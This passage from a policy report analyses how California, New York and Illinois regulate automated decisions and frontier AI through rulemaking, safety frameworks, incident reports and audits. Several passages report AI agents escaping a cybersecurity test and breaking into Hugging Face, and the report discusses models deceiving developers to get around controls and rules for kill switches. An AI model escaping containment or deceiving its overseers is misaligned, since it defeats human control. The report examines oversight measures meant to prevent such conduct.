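The limit gives agencies a reason to settle arguments before issuing formal notice, as the CPPA tried to do for a year. It keeps proposals from lingering for five years, as some federal ones have, but it also makes rulemaking look faster than it is. The ADMT rules took ten months from formal notice to approval, but almost twenty-two from the first public draft.

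### How the definition shrank

The first draft defined ADMT as any system, software or process that handled personal information and used computation, even in part, to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking" (Hunton Andrews Kurth's *California Privacy Protection Agency Publishes Draft Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). The definition included profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behavior. The draft would have let consumers opt out of profiling at work, at school, in public places and for advertising.

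By March 2024 the agency had changed "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate," meaning that the software's output was a key factor in a person's decision. It kept that wording in the formal proposal of November 2024.

The final rule covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement." According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

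Suppose a large property company uses software to score people who apply to rent its apartments.

| How the company uses the score | First draft (2023) | Formal proposal (2024) | Final rule (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone below a cutoff | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A leasing agent decides after looking only at the score | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trained agent reads the full application, gives the score most weight and may overrule it | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
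| The same agent treats the score as a minor factor | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

When the rule covers a decision, the company must give notice before it uses the software and explain on request how the software handled the applicant's data. It must let her either opt out or appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. Some hiring and work-assignment tools are exempt from the opt-out. The rules apply only to businesses that the privacy act covers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, those are businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no such minimum.

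The board also removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the decisions the rule covers, and it dropped the separate opt-outs for profiling.

Board member Alastair Mactaggart, the real estate developer who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, was an early critic of the broad draft. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* reports that he thought it went beyond the statute and burdened businesses too heavily. Industry groups agreed, and some legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom also objected. Newsom sent his letter in late April 2025, after the board had asked staff to cut the draft, so it cannot have prompted that decision, though it may have affected how much the board cut.

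### Why "artificial intelligence" disappeared

The 2024 proposal defined "artificial intelligence" and attached duties to it, but the final text does not use the term. Under the proposal, for example, some companies that trained AI on personal information would have had to assess the privacy risks first and give facts about the system to other businesses that used it.

The agency said that its privacy rules apply to personal information whatever technology a company uses, and that dropping the references to AI would make the rules easier to implement "at this time." One commenter feared that companies would now call their algorithms AI and claim an exemption. CPPA staff replied that the definition of ADMT covers any technology that replaces human decisions. A language model that rejects rental applicants by itself is therefore ADMT.

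Other accounts put more weight on politics. StateScoop attributes the deletion to lobbying by Newsom and industry, while Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, writes that the agency wanted the legislature to weigh in first. The two explanations are compatible because both Newsom and industry groups argued that a privacy agency should not set general AI policy.

Removing the term itself did consumers little harm. The larger loss was that the agency also dropped most of the duties on companies that build AI, although companies must still assess the risks of training certain systems on personal information.

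Legislation has not filled the gap. California's frontier AI statute of September 2025 concerns the most advanced models, not decisions about individuals. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers.

### Half the cost, on paper

The agency estimated that the whole package, which includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses $9.725 billion over ten years as first proposed and $4.835 billion after the changes. The ADMT rules account for $448 million, or 9%, of the revised estimate, and the audits for 71%. The agency expects 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses it regulates, to have ADMT duties, which would cost them an average of about $86,000 each over the decade.

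Narrower rules explain only part of the saving. The agency also changed its assumption about how much security work companies already do, which would have lowered the estimate even if the rules had stayed the same.

The benefit estimates are harder to believe. The agency raised its ten-year figure from $186 billion to $282 billion, although the final rules require lighter audits that begin later. It counted only avoided cybercrime and put no dollar value on a person's right to contest an automated decision, so its figures cannot show whether narrowing the ADMT rules was worth the saving.

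### How a California court would review the rules

California courts never adopted *Chevron*, so *Loper Bright* changed little for state agencies. The leading case is *Yamaha Corporation of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had bought musical instruments without paying tax because it planned to resell them, then gave some away as promotion. The state tax board's lawyers had said in a published summary that such gifts were taxable. The California Supreme Court had to decide how much weight courts should give that opinion.

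It distinguished two kinds of agency action. When an agency uses lawmaking power delegated by the legislature, the resulting rule binds almost like a statute. A court asks only whether the rule falls within the delegated power, which the judge decides without deference, and whether it is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. When an agency merely interprets a law, as the tax board's lawyers had, the judge decides what the law means and weighs the agency's view much as federal judges do under *Skidmore*, giving it more weight if it went through public comment.

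The ADMT definition belongs mostly to the first kind, because voters told the agency to write these rules and left the term open. A court would probably accept either "substantially facilitate" or "substantially replace" as reasonable. The dropped opt-out for advertising was more vulnerable. CalChamber (2025) argued that the proposal conflicted with rights and exemptions in the statute, and a judge would have decided that question independently.

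The narrowing therefore made a business lawsuit less likely to succeed. It also made one less likely to be filed, since many industry groups that had fought earlier drafts spoke in favor of the final one. Privacy advocates could sue because Proposition 24 explicitly mentions profiling, and the final rules give no general right to opt out of it. But a court that reviews only for reasonable necessity may be reluctant to order an agency to regulate more.

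### "Nothing is written in stone"

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, called the final rules "gutted." EPIC's litigation director, John Davisson, said the board had "hollowed out" the risk assessment rules, according to IAPP.

The charge is largely fair as a description of the ADMT rules' scope. The agency estimates that nine in ten businesses it regulates will have no ADMT duties. A company can also avoid the rules by giving a trained employee the authority and time to review each case. That review is a real improvement for the applicant, but she loses the right to an explanation even if the score still mattered most in the decision.

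The critics' strongest example comes from TechEquity, a nonprofit, which warned that insurers could escape the rule by having doctors approve software's decisions. It cited a report that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. The rule's test for human involvement would probably catch this practice, since a doctor can hardly analyze "any other information" in that time. The more certain gap is that the board removed insurance from the list of covered decisions.

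The California Civil Rights Council's rules against employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, fill part of the gap for job applicants because they also apply to software that only assists a human decision.

Board members answered that the rules were a start. "Nothing is written in stone," Mactaggart said at the July 2025 vote, and his colleague Drew Liebert told privacy advocates, "We're not done." The agency's formal explanation reserves the right to revisit the definitions of ADMT and "significant decision." The agency can legally do so because its delegation has no expiry date. At the pace of the first rulemaking, a revision would take about ten months from notice to approval.

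The board has not yet used that power to make any important change to what the rules require of AI. CalPrivacy (2026) opened a new formal rulemaking on December 4, 2026, with comments due by January 20, 2027, but it concerns the browser signals that tell websites not to sell a visitor's data. The package before the board in November also touched the sections on opting out of ADMT and getting access to information about it, according to CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026). The agency's announcement mentions only technical revisions for clarity and no change to ADMT rights. Separate staff proposals in Zhao and Shaikh's *Notices & Disclosures* (2026) list the ADMT notice among existing duties without proposing to change it.

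The agency has a good reason to wait, since companies have not yet had to comply, but it will learn slowly. The first risk assessment filings are not due until April 1, 2028, and they will contain counts and categories, not descriptions of the software. Staff can demand the full reports, which companies must supply within 30 days. But where a person makes the final decision, many companies will have no ADMT records to send, so the agency will know least about the tools it chose to leave out of the rule.

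Different people will decide whether the agency reviews its rules. Executive director Tom Kemp, who had said the agency would monitor the rules and adjust them, is leaving in December 2026, according to *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026). A new governor takes office in January 2027 and will control two of the board's five seats.

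## New York: a standing office for frontier AI

New York placed its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which already supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms. This avoided the delay at California's privacy agency, which spent its first year without staff. The office will carry out the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which covers frontier developers and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It can probably add reporting duties by rule within a few months, but its power to require safeguards is much more doubtful.

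### A ban that never took effect

The bill that legislators passed in 2025 went further than today's act, barring companies from releasing unsafe models (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). The state's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted changes before she would sign, and proposed replacing the bill's text with wording close to California's frontier AI law (Axios, 2025, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*). Legislators resisted and won back some provisions (City & State, 2025).

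Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments repealed and replaced the whole article, so the ban on releasing unsafe models never took effect. That history would matter if the office tried to restore a similar ban by rule.

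### What the statute fixes

The final text, which the New York State Senate publishes, applies to developers that train models using more than a fixed amount of computation. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

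Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a *critical safety incident* within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The attorney general can sue for fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only if the developer is large. A start-up that has trained a frontier model but earns little must still report incidents, though the act sets no fine if it doesn't. The office cannot add one, because an agency cannot create a fine that the legislature left out.

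| Matter | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered, 72-hour deadline, fines | Legislature | New statute |
| Additional reports to the office or the public | Office, probably | Rule |
| Federal reporting schemes that can replace the state's | Office | Rule |
| Registration form | Office | Usually no rule needed |
| Timetable for one company's internal-risk summaries | Office and that company | Written agreement |

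Starting in 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report, which it can use to recommend changes to the act. New York's legislature convenes every January, so legislators could take up a recommendation soon after receiving it.

### The power to write rules

The rulemaking section authorizes the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed." The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples include information gathered after an incident.

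Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, which is fair where reports are concerned. A challenger could argue that the office may study extra reports but not require them, because the first sentence uses "adopt" and the second only "consider." A court would probably reject that argument, since an agency doesn't need statutory permission to consider something, but the legislature could have avoided the question by repeating "adopt."

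The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models from a cybersecurity test shows why the second sentence matters. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). The act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

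A lawyer could argue that the agents found a gap in the controls without deceiving anyone, in which case the company would owe no report. The office cannot rewrite the definition, but it could probably require a separate report whenever a model gets out of a test environment, even if nobody is hurt. The attorney general could probably seek fines from companies that ignored that requirement, since she can sue over a failure to send any document required "under this article."

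### What the office has done so far

Hochul named the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On September 21, 2026, she announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DFS employees with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

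Registration opened on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1. A week after it opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Dividing responsibility between DFS and the attorney general makes the law somewhat more durable. The governor appoints the DFS superintendent, but voters elect the attorney general, so a governor who lost interest in the act could not stop her from suing.

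The act sets no budget. It requires large developers to pay all the costs of administering it in "pro rata shares," but does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million. If the shares depended on revenue, the largest would pay most of the bill. The office could set the formula by rule.

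A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties totals $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The unpaid fees and the attorney general's fines are stronger reasons to comply.

As of early December 2026, DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules under the act. It could open registration without a rule, because the act lets it prescribe the form. But it no longer has time to complete a new rule by January 1 under the ordinary procedure.

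### How New York makes a rule

Under the State Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes its proposal in the weekly *State Register* with an estimate of the costs. The public has at least 60 days to comment, and the agency must respond to the comments. If it changes the text substantially, it must take comments for another 45 days. A proposal lapses after a year unless the agency adopts or revises it. The final rule takes effect when the agency publishes notice of its adoption.

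An uncontroversial rule can therefore go from proposal to law in about three months, much faster than a major federal rule. A joint commission of legislators can criticize a rule but cannot veto it. Challengers usually have four months to sue, so New York rules are much less exposed to the late lawsuits that *Corner Post* allows against federal ones.

DFS's record suggests that an important update takes longer. In November 2022 it proposed a major revision of its cybersecurity regulation, which had been in force since 2017, and it adopted the revision a year later, after publishing a second draft. DIGIT might move faster on a short rule about one kind of report, which only a few companies would have to file.

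An agency can also issue an *emergency rule*, which takes effect as soon as the agency files it with the secretary of state. The agency must find that immediate action is necessary for public health, safety or general welfare, and that the usual wait would harm the public interest. The rule lasts up to 90 days, and the agency can renew it for up to 60 days at a time. DFS kept its rules for mortgage servicers in force this way from 2010 until it adopted permanent ones in 2019. If another model escaped from a test, DIGIT could probably issue an emergency rule within days requiring reports of such escapes, then go through the ordinary procedure while that rule was in force.

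An emergency rule must still fall within the agency's legal power, so issuing a rule faster would not help DIGIT if a court found that the subject was for the legislature to decide.

### The kill switch as a test

At the September press conference, Hochul raised the idea of a "kill switch" to shut down an AI model in an emergency. Accounts differ on how far she went. Spangler reported that the state could "investigate" such safeguards, although his article's summary line uses "require." Clark (2026) wrote in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* that the state could "consider" them. None of these accounts describes a plan for DIGIT to issue rules.

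Suppose DIGIT issued a rule requiring every large developer to be able to shut down, within one hour of an order from the office, all the copies of a model that the developer runs. Developers would sue, and a New York court would turn to *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). The case serves a purpose similar to the federal major questions doctrine, but it applies to small rules as well as large ones.

In *Boreali*, a state health council had banned smoking in many indoor public places. A statute let it regulate matters affecting public health, which smoke plainly does. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, still struck down the ban because the council had made policy that belonged to the legislature. It relied on four considerations:

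1. The council had weighed broad social goals against each other without guidance from the legislature. It exempted bars and small restaurants, for example, to protect businesses and not health.
2. It had written a comprehensive code on a clean slate instead of filling in the details of a legislative policy.
3. Legislators had tried repeatedly to agree on smoking restrictions and failed. They had considered about forty bills.
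4. The council had not needed any special expertise in health to write the rules.

Later decisions treat these as overlapping guidelines that a court need not weigh equally. In 2014 the Court of Appeals used them to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. In 2016 it upheld a ban on smoking in parts of state parks. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), it upheld only part of a regulation on executive pay at health care providers. The court allowed the limit on paying executives with state money, which the health department was responsible for overseeing, but rejected a limit that also covered pay from private sources.

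The test and these outcomes are settled. No court appears to have interpreted the RAISE Act, so how the test would apply to a kill switch is an inference.

The first consideration probably counts against the rule. Hospitals and banks may rely on a model that DIGIT wants to shut down, so a shutdown could hurt people. The act gives no guidance on how much danger would justify that harm, so DIGIT would have to decide. If it exempted models that hospitals use, the exemption would look much like the one for small restaurants. DIGIT could answer that the legislature defined the danger. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways.

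The second rule, which requires a kill switch, would be harder for DIGIT to defend. DIGIT would argue that a kill switch is a detail of an existing duty, since each framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents. But the act lets each company choose its own response and requires it to publish and follow that choice, so a rule that dictates the response would replace the act's policy with a different one. *LeadingAge* suggests that a court would uphold rules on what companies must tell the state and strike down a rule on how they must build and run their models, though the analogy is loose.

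The third also favors the developers. New York courts often give little weight to failed bills, because legislators may drop a bill for many reasons, but here legislators enacted a ban on releasing unsafe models and then repealed it. A kill switch differs from a release ban, so DIGIT could say that legislators never rejected this particular safeguard. Legislators are now considering a bill closer to it, which its sponsors call the RAISE Act 2.0. The bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power that companies use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If the bill failed and DIGIT then adopted similar powers by rule, its position would be worse than it is today.

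The fourth consideration, expertise, could favor DIGIT if it did the technical work. A ban on smoking in restaurants is simple, but a shutdown rule must specify which copies of a model count, how quickly they must stop and how to test this without disrupting customers. A court would look for evidence that engineers had worked on those questions. DIGIT would have trouble producing that evidence this year because its first full-time hire is a lawyer.

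Together, these points suggest that the rule would probably fail. A narrower rule would be much safer. DIGIT could require each large developer to report whether it can shut down its models, how long this would take and when it last tried. That is a "reporting requirement" in the ordinary sense. The rule could also do more than compel disclosure, because a company that put a shutdown procedure into its published framework would have to follow it, and the attorney general could seek fines if it did not. But the company would choose the procedure and could later change it, as long as it published a justification within 30 days.

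If the state wants a mandatory kill switch, the legislature should write the requirement into the act and let DIGIT define the technical terms. The RAISE Act 2.0 would do part of this, but its sponsors introduced it only in late October 2026. Bills lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends on December 31, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January.

### Why a financial regulator?

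DFS had staff, lawyers and an enforcement record before the RAISE Act existed. In 2025 its superintendent described three years of investment in people and technology (Insurance Journal, 2025). Since 2017, companies under its cybersecurity regulation have had to report serious incidents within 72 hours, so the department has years of experience with the kind of report AI developers must now file. Fees from those it supervises pay most of its costs. The legislature must still approve the spending, but fee funding makes it easier to keep an office going in a bad budget year.

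The department also tends to ask questions before it writes rules. On December 3, 2026, it requested information about financial firms' use of AI agents that carry out tasks for customers with little supervision (Faridi (2026), in *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight*). In 2024 it issued guidance to insurers on using AI to set prices, and to financial firms on cybersecurity threats from AI. These steps concern financial firms, not frontier developers, but they suggest the department can keep up with changing technology without a new statute each time.

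Knowing how banks use AI is different from judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen. The state is trying to build the second skill elsewhere. On November 10 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will test frontier systems independently, with a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others (Spangler 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The center could advise DIGIT, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the center access to unreleased models.

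The more serious limitation is that the RAISE Act gives DFS none of the legal powers over AI developers that make its supervision of banks effective. DFS licenses banks, sends examiners to inspect their records and can take away their licenses. DIGIT will receive documents that AI companies write about themselves, but the act gives it no express power to check those documents by inspecting the models. The RAISE Act 2.0 would address this by requiring developers to undergo evaluation by independent, state-licensed examiners. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, or companies will be able to "run circles around them."

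The office's scope could also become a problem. Hochul plans for DIGIT to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws generally, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). A small staff that also covers social media and consumer technology may have little time for frontier models. Housing the office in DFS was still probably the fastest way to get a working regulator. The office's weakness is the limited authority the legislature gave it, and moving it to another department would not change that.

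### Sharing reports with other states

The link to financial regulation could also help states that have no frontier AI office. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This sharing would not require new legislation. A state could then learn of an incident at a company outside its borders in time to respond.

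The RAISE Act supports the idea of a shared platform. It lets DIGIT send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and does not limit these to bodies in New York, so DIGIT could send reports to other states or to federal agencies. The act exempts the reports from New York's public records law, but the exemption does not bind other states, and a report sent to a state with broader disclosure rules might become public there. A shared platform would need agreements that keep the reports confidential. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to put as little as possible in them.

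## California and Illinois: yearly recommendations and outside auditors

New York's office can add reporting duties by rule, but California and Illinois gave their agencies almost no power to write rules for frontier developers. Their laws depend on safety plans written by the companies, yearly advice to legislators, and outside auditors. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of the three, only Illinois requires a yearly audit.

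### Rules that each company writes for itself

Governor Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), whose findings cite that report. As in New York, the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it keeps unreleased models secure and how it uses outside evaluators, but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

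The company must then follow its framework. If it doesn't, or if it misleads the public about whether it does, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The rules on reviewing and changing a framework match New York's, so the company may revise it at any time if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

After OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026, any large developer could within days have added a promise to run such tests only on machines with no internet connection. Breaking the promise would then have violated state law, although no official had written a rule. An agency could hardly have acted that fast. But competitors would not have had to make the same promise, and the developer could have withdrawn it just as quickly.

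The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little. If a company's framework commits it to asking each new model 200 expert-written questions about pathogens, the attorney general can prove a violation by showing that it asked only 150. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", a violation is very hard to prove.

### Counting computation

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A data center with 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days. The count includes later training as well as the first run. If a developer uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the first run and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the act applies.

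The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger but a convenient legal trigger. A company can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it from the size of the data center. A test based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but a company would learn whether the law covered its model only after building it.

The computation threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, because dangerous models can then fall below it. Developers also use more computation every year, so ordinary models rise above it. The act then covers smaller companies that legislators wanted to spare, although it gives them only the lighter duties.

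### A capable model below the threshold

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue releases a model in February 2027. The company used 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train the model, partly on text that a much larger model had written. Independent testers find that the new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus.

The larger model's computation probably doesn't count, because the act adds up only the original training run and later changes to the same model. The smaller model's total is therefore 40% of California's threshold, though four times the European Union's. The company need not apply its framework to the smaller model, publish a safety report on it or tell the state if somebody uses it in an attack. If the company has also trained a model above the threshold, SB 53's whistleblower rules still cover all of its general-purpose models, so it could not punish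 a safety employee who warned the attorney general about the smaller one.

Only California's legislature can change the act's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," which set its scope. To keep that scope current, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions.

In this example, the department's first report would be due a month before the model's release, so the report due January 1, 2028, would be the first to cover the model. If legislators then introduced a bill and followed the 2026 calendar given in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), they would have until August 31 to pass it, and the governor would have until September 30 to sign it. Most California laws take effect the following January 1, so the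 new threshold would apply from January 1, 2029, twenty-three months after the release.

Legislators don't have to wait for the report. If they passed the change in 2027, it could take effect on January 1, 2028, eleven months after the report's release. An urgent bill can take effect at once if two-thirds of each house votes for it. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), SB 53 went from introduction to law in 265 days, slightly less than Bednar's average for a federal rule. A full-time legislature can therefore work about as fast as an agency once it decides to act, but it doesn't have to follow the department's advice. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that seemingly minor disputes over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

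Even a prompt correction may be out of date when it takes effect. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, and the January 2028 report finds that 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations are enough for a dangerous model. By the time a threshold at that level took effect a year later, 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> would be enough.

The department's instructions also don't cover the whole problem. It must keep the definitions aimed at models "at the frontier" of AI development, but a model can be dangerous without being among the most advanced. The legislature acknowledged this possibility in a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The yearly review also leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which is as unclear as New York's about models that escape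 from a test.

### The one rule California can write

SB 53 gives agencies only one power to make regulations. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A company can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, and breaking them violates the California act, even if they appear only in guidance. The office cannot use this power to change the threshold, the ten topics or the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

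As in Texas, challengers have almost no agency rule to attack, but federal law could override the act.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's text, including the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, so it would not cover the virus-making model either. Large developers must publish and follow a framework from January 1, 2028.

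From that date they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require that they be read on its premises and that no notes be taken. The auditor signs a report stating whether the company has "substantially complied," listing any material deviations and assessing its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

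Levi and colleagues describe this as an audit of compliance with the act, but the act limits it to the section on frameworks and related disclosures, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported incidents on time.

The auditor also does not have to decide whether the framework is good. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that answers more than 80% of its pathogen questions as well as an expert would. The auditor checks that the company asked the questions, scored the answers honestly and held back every model that exceeded the limit. A company that did all this has complied, even if 80% was a reckless limit.

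State officials may learn less than the auditor does, because they can request the audit report only "with redactions." The act exempts unredacted audit reports from the public records law, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, but no provision clearly entitles officials to them.

### A rules committee with little to review

None of the main sections of SB 315 expressly lets the emergency management agency write rules. By contrast, another Illinois bill, HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, provided for rulemaking by the attorney general. Under SB 315, the agency can design a disclosure form, divide its costs among the large developers and list on its website any federal rules that companies may follow instead. From January 1, 2029, it must also send legislators a yearly report recommending any updates to the act.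 The recommendations can concern any part of the act, while California's department advises on three definitions.

If legislators later gave the agency power over audits, Illinois's Joint Committee on Administrative Rules, a panel of twelve legislators, would review its rules. If the agency proposed that every audit check whether models can break out of a test environment, it would take comments for at least 45 days and then send the rule to the committee, which normally has another 45 days to review it. If eight members found the rule a serious threat to the public interest, safety or welfare, the agency could not adopt it unless the committee reversed its decision or both houses voted to lift the block.

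This is a weaker barrier than the ratification laws in states such as Utah, because the agency can go ahead if the committee does nothing. But eight legislators could stop the audit rule without a vote in either chamber. The arrangement raises the same constitutional question as Louisiana's committee approval.

The committee could have a role even under the present act, because Illinois law treats nearly any agency statement of general application as a rule. If the agency used its disclosure form to demand new kinds of safety information, a developer could object that the agency had made a rule without following rulemaking procedure, and probably without the power to make one.

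### California's approved auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a process for the state to approve *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish the approval criteria by January 1, 2028. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers whether the applicant is competent and independent. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must review the criteria "regularly" and revise them as technology and industry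 practice change.

Earlier versions of the act gave more power to auditors or to the state. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a paper from the legal think tank LawAI, describes one that would have protected developers from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes another, in which a new state commission would have written the standards. The final act has neither the protection nor the commission. A developer can show a court that it passed an audit, but the result is not conclusive. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme "voluntary."

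It is unclear how quickly the agency can revise its criteria. The act requires the agency to post them online and does not mention regulations. But California's procedure act generally bars agencies from using generally applicable standards that have not been through public notice and legal review. If that restriction applies here, a revision could take months, as the privacy agency's rules did.

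AB 1405 expressly lets the same agency adopt regulations for auditors, though not for developers. The agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date no one may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 describes such an audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. It expected an earlier draft of the bill to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

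California's designations may shape audits in Illinois. SB 315 requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence," and a California designation would be a convenient way to prove it. Illinois companies and auditors could come to rely on California criteria that no Illinois official has approved.

### Who writes the standards

| What can go out of date | Who writes it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
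| 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in both states | Legislature | New statute |
| Safety framework in both states | Each large developer | Company publishes the new text and its reasons |
| Method of an Illinois audit | Auditors and their professional bodies | Professional practice changes, with no state approval |
| Criteria for a California IVO | Government Operations Agency | Agency revises the published criteria |
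| Tests that a California IVO uses | Each IVO | IVO summarizes its methods in a yearly report |
| Independence rules for California auditors | Legislature, with details from the agency | Statute or regulation |

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from financial auditing, where accountants' professional bodies write standards on planning, evidence and independence. Those standards don't cover how to test whether a model can help make a virus, so the technical content must come from "best practices," which the act names nobody to define. The first audit firms will probably define them, and a developer might object, since courts limit how far a legislature may delegate lawmaking to private bodies.

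### The case for private standards first

Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, recommend voluntary standards that companies and other interested groups agree on through an open process. They call this a "second-best" approach for when practical constraints rule out ideal governance, and cite its success with earlier digital technologies. The argument is strongest for technical details such as which questions best reveal a model's knowledge of pathogens. Experts can replace a bad set of questions without a new law, and legislators can later require a method that has already worked. According to LawAI's summary, supporters of private verification also argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition pushes them to keep their standards current.

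Companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers, who would then be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the group that backed SB 813. Legislators removed that protection from the bill, so companies have less to gain from an audit.

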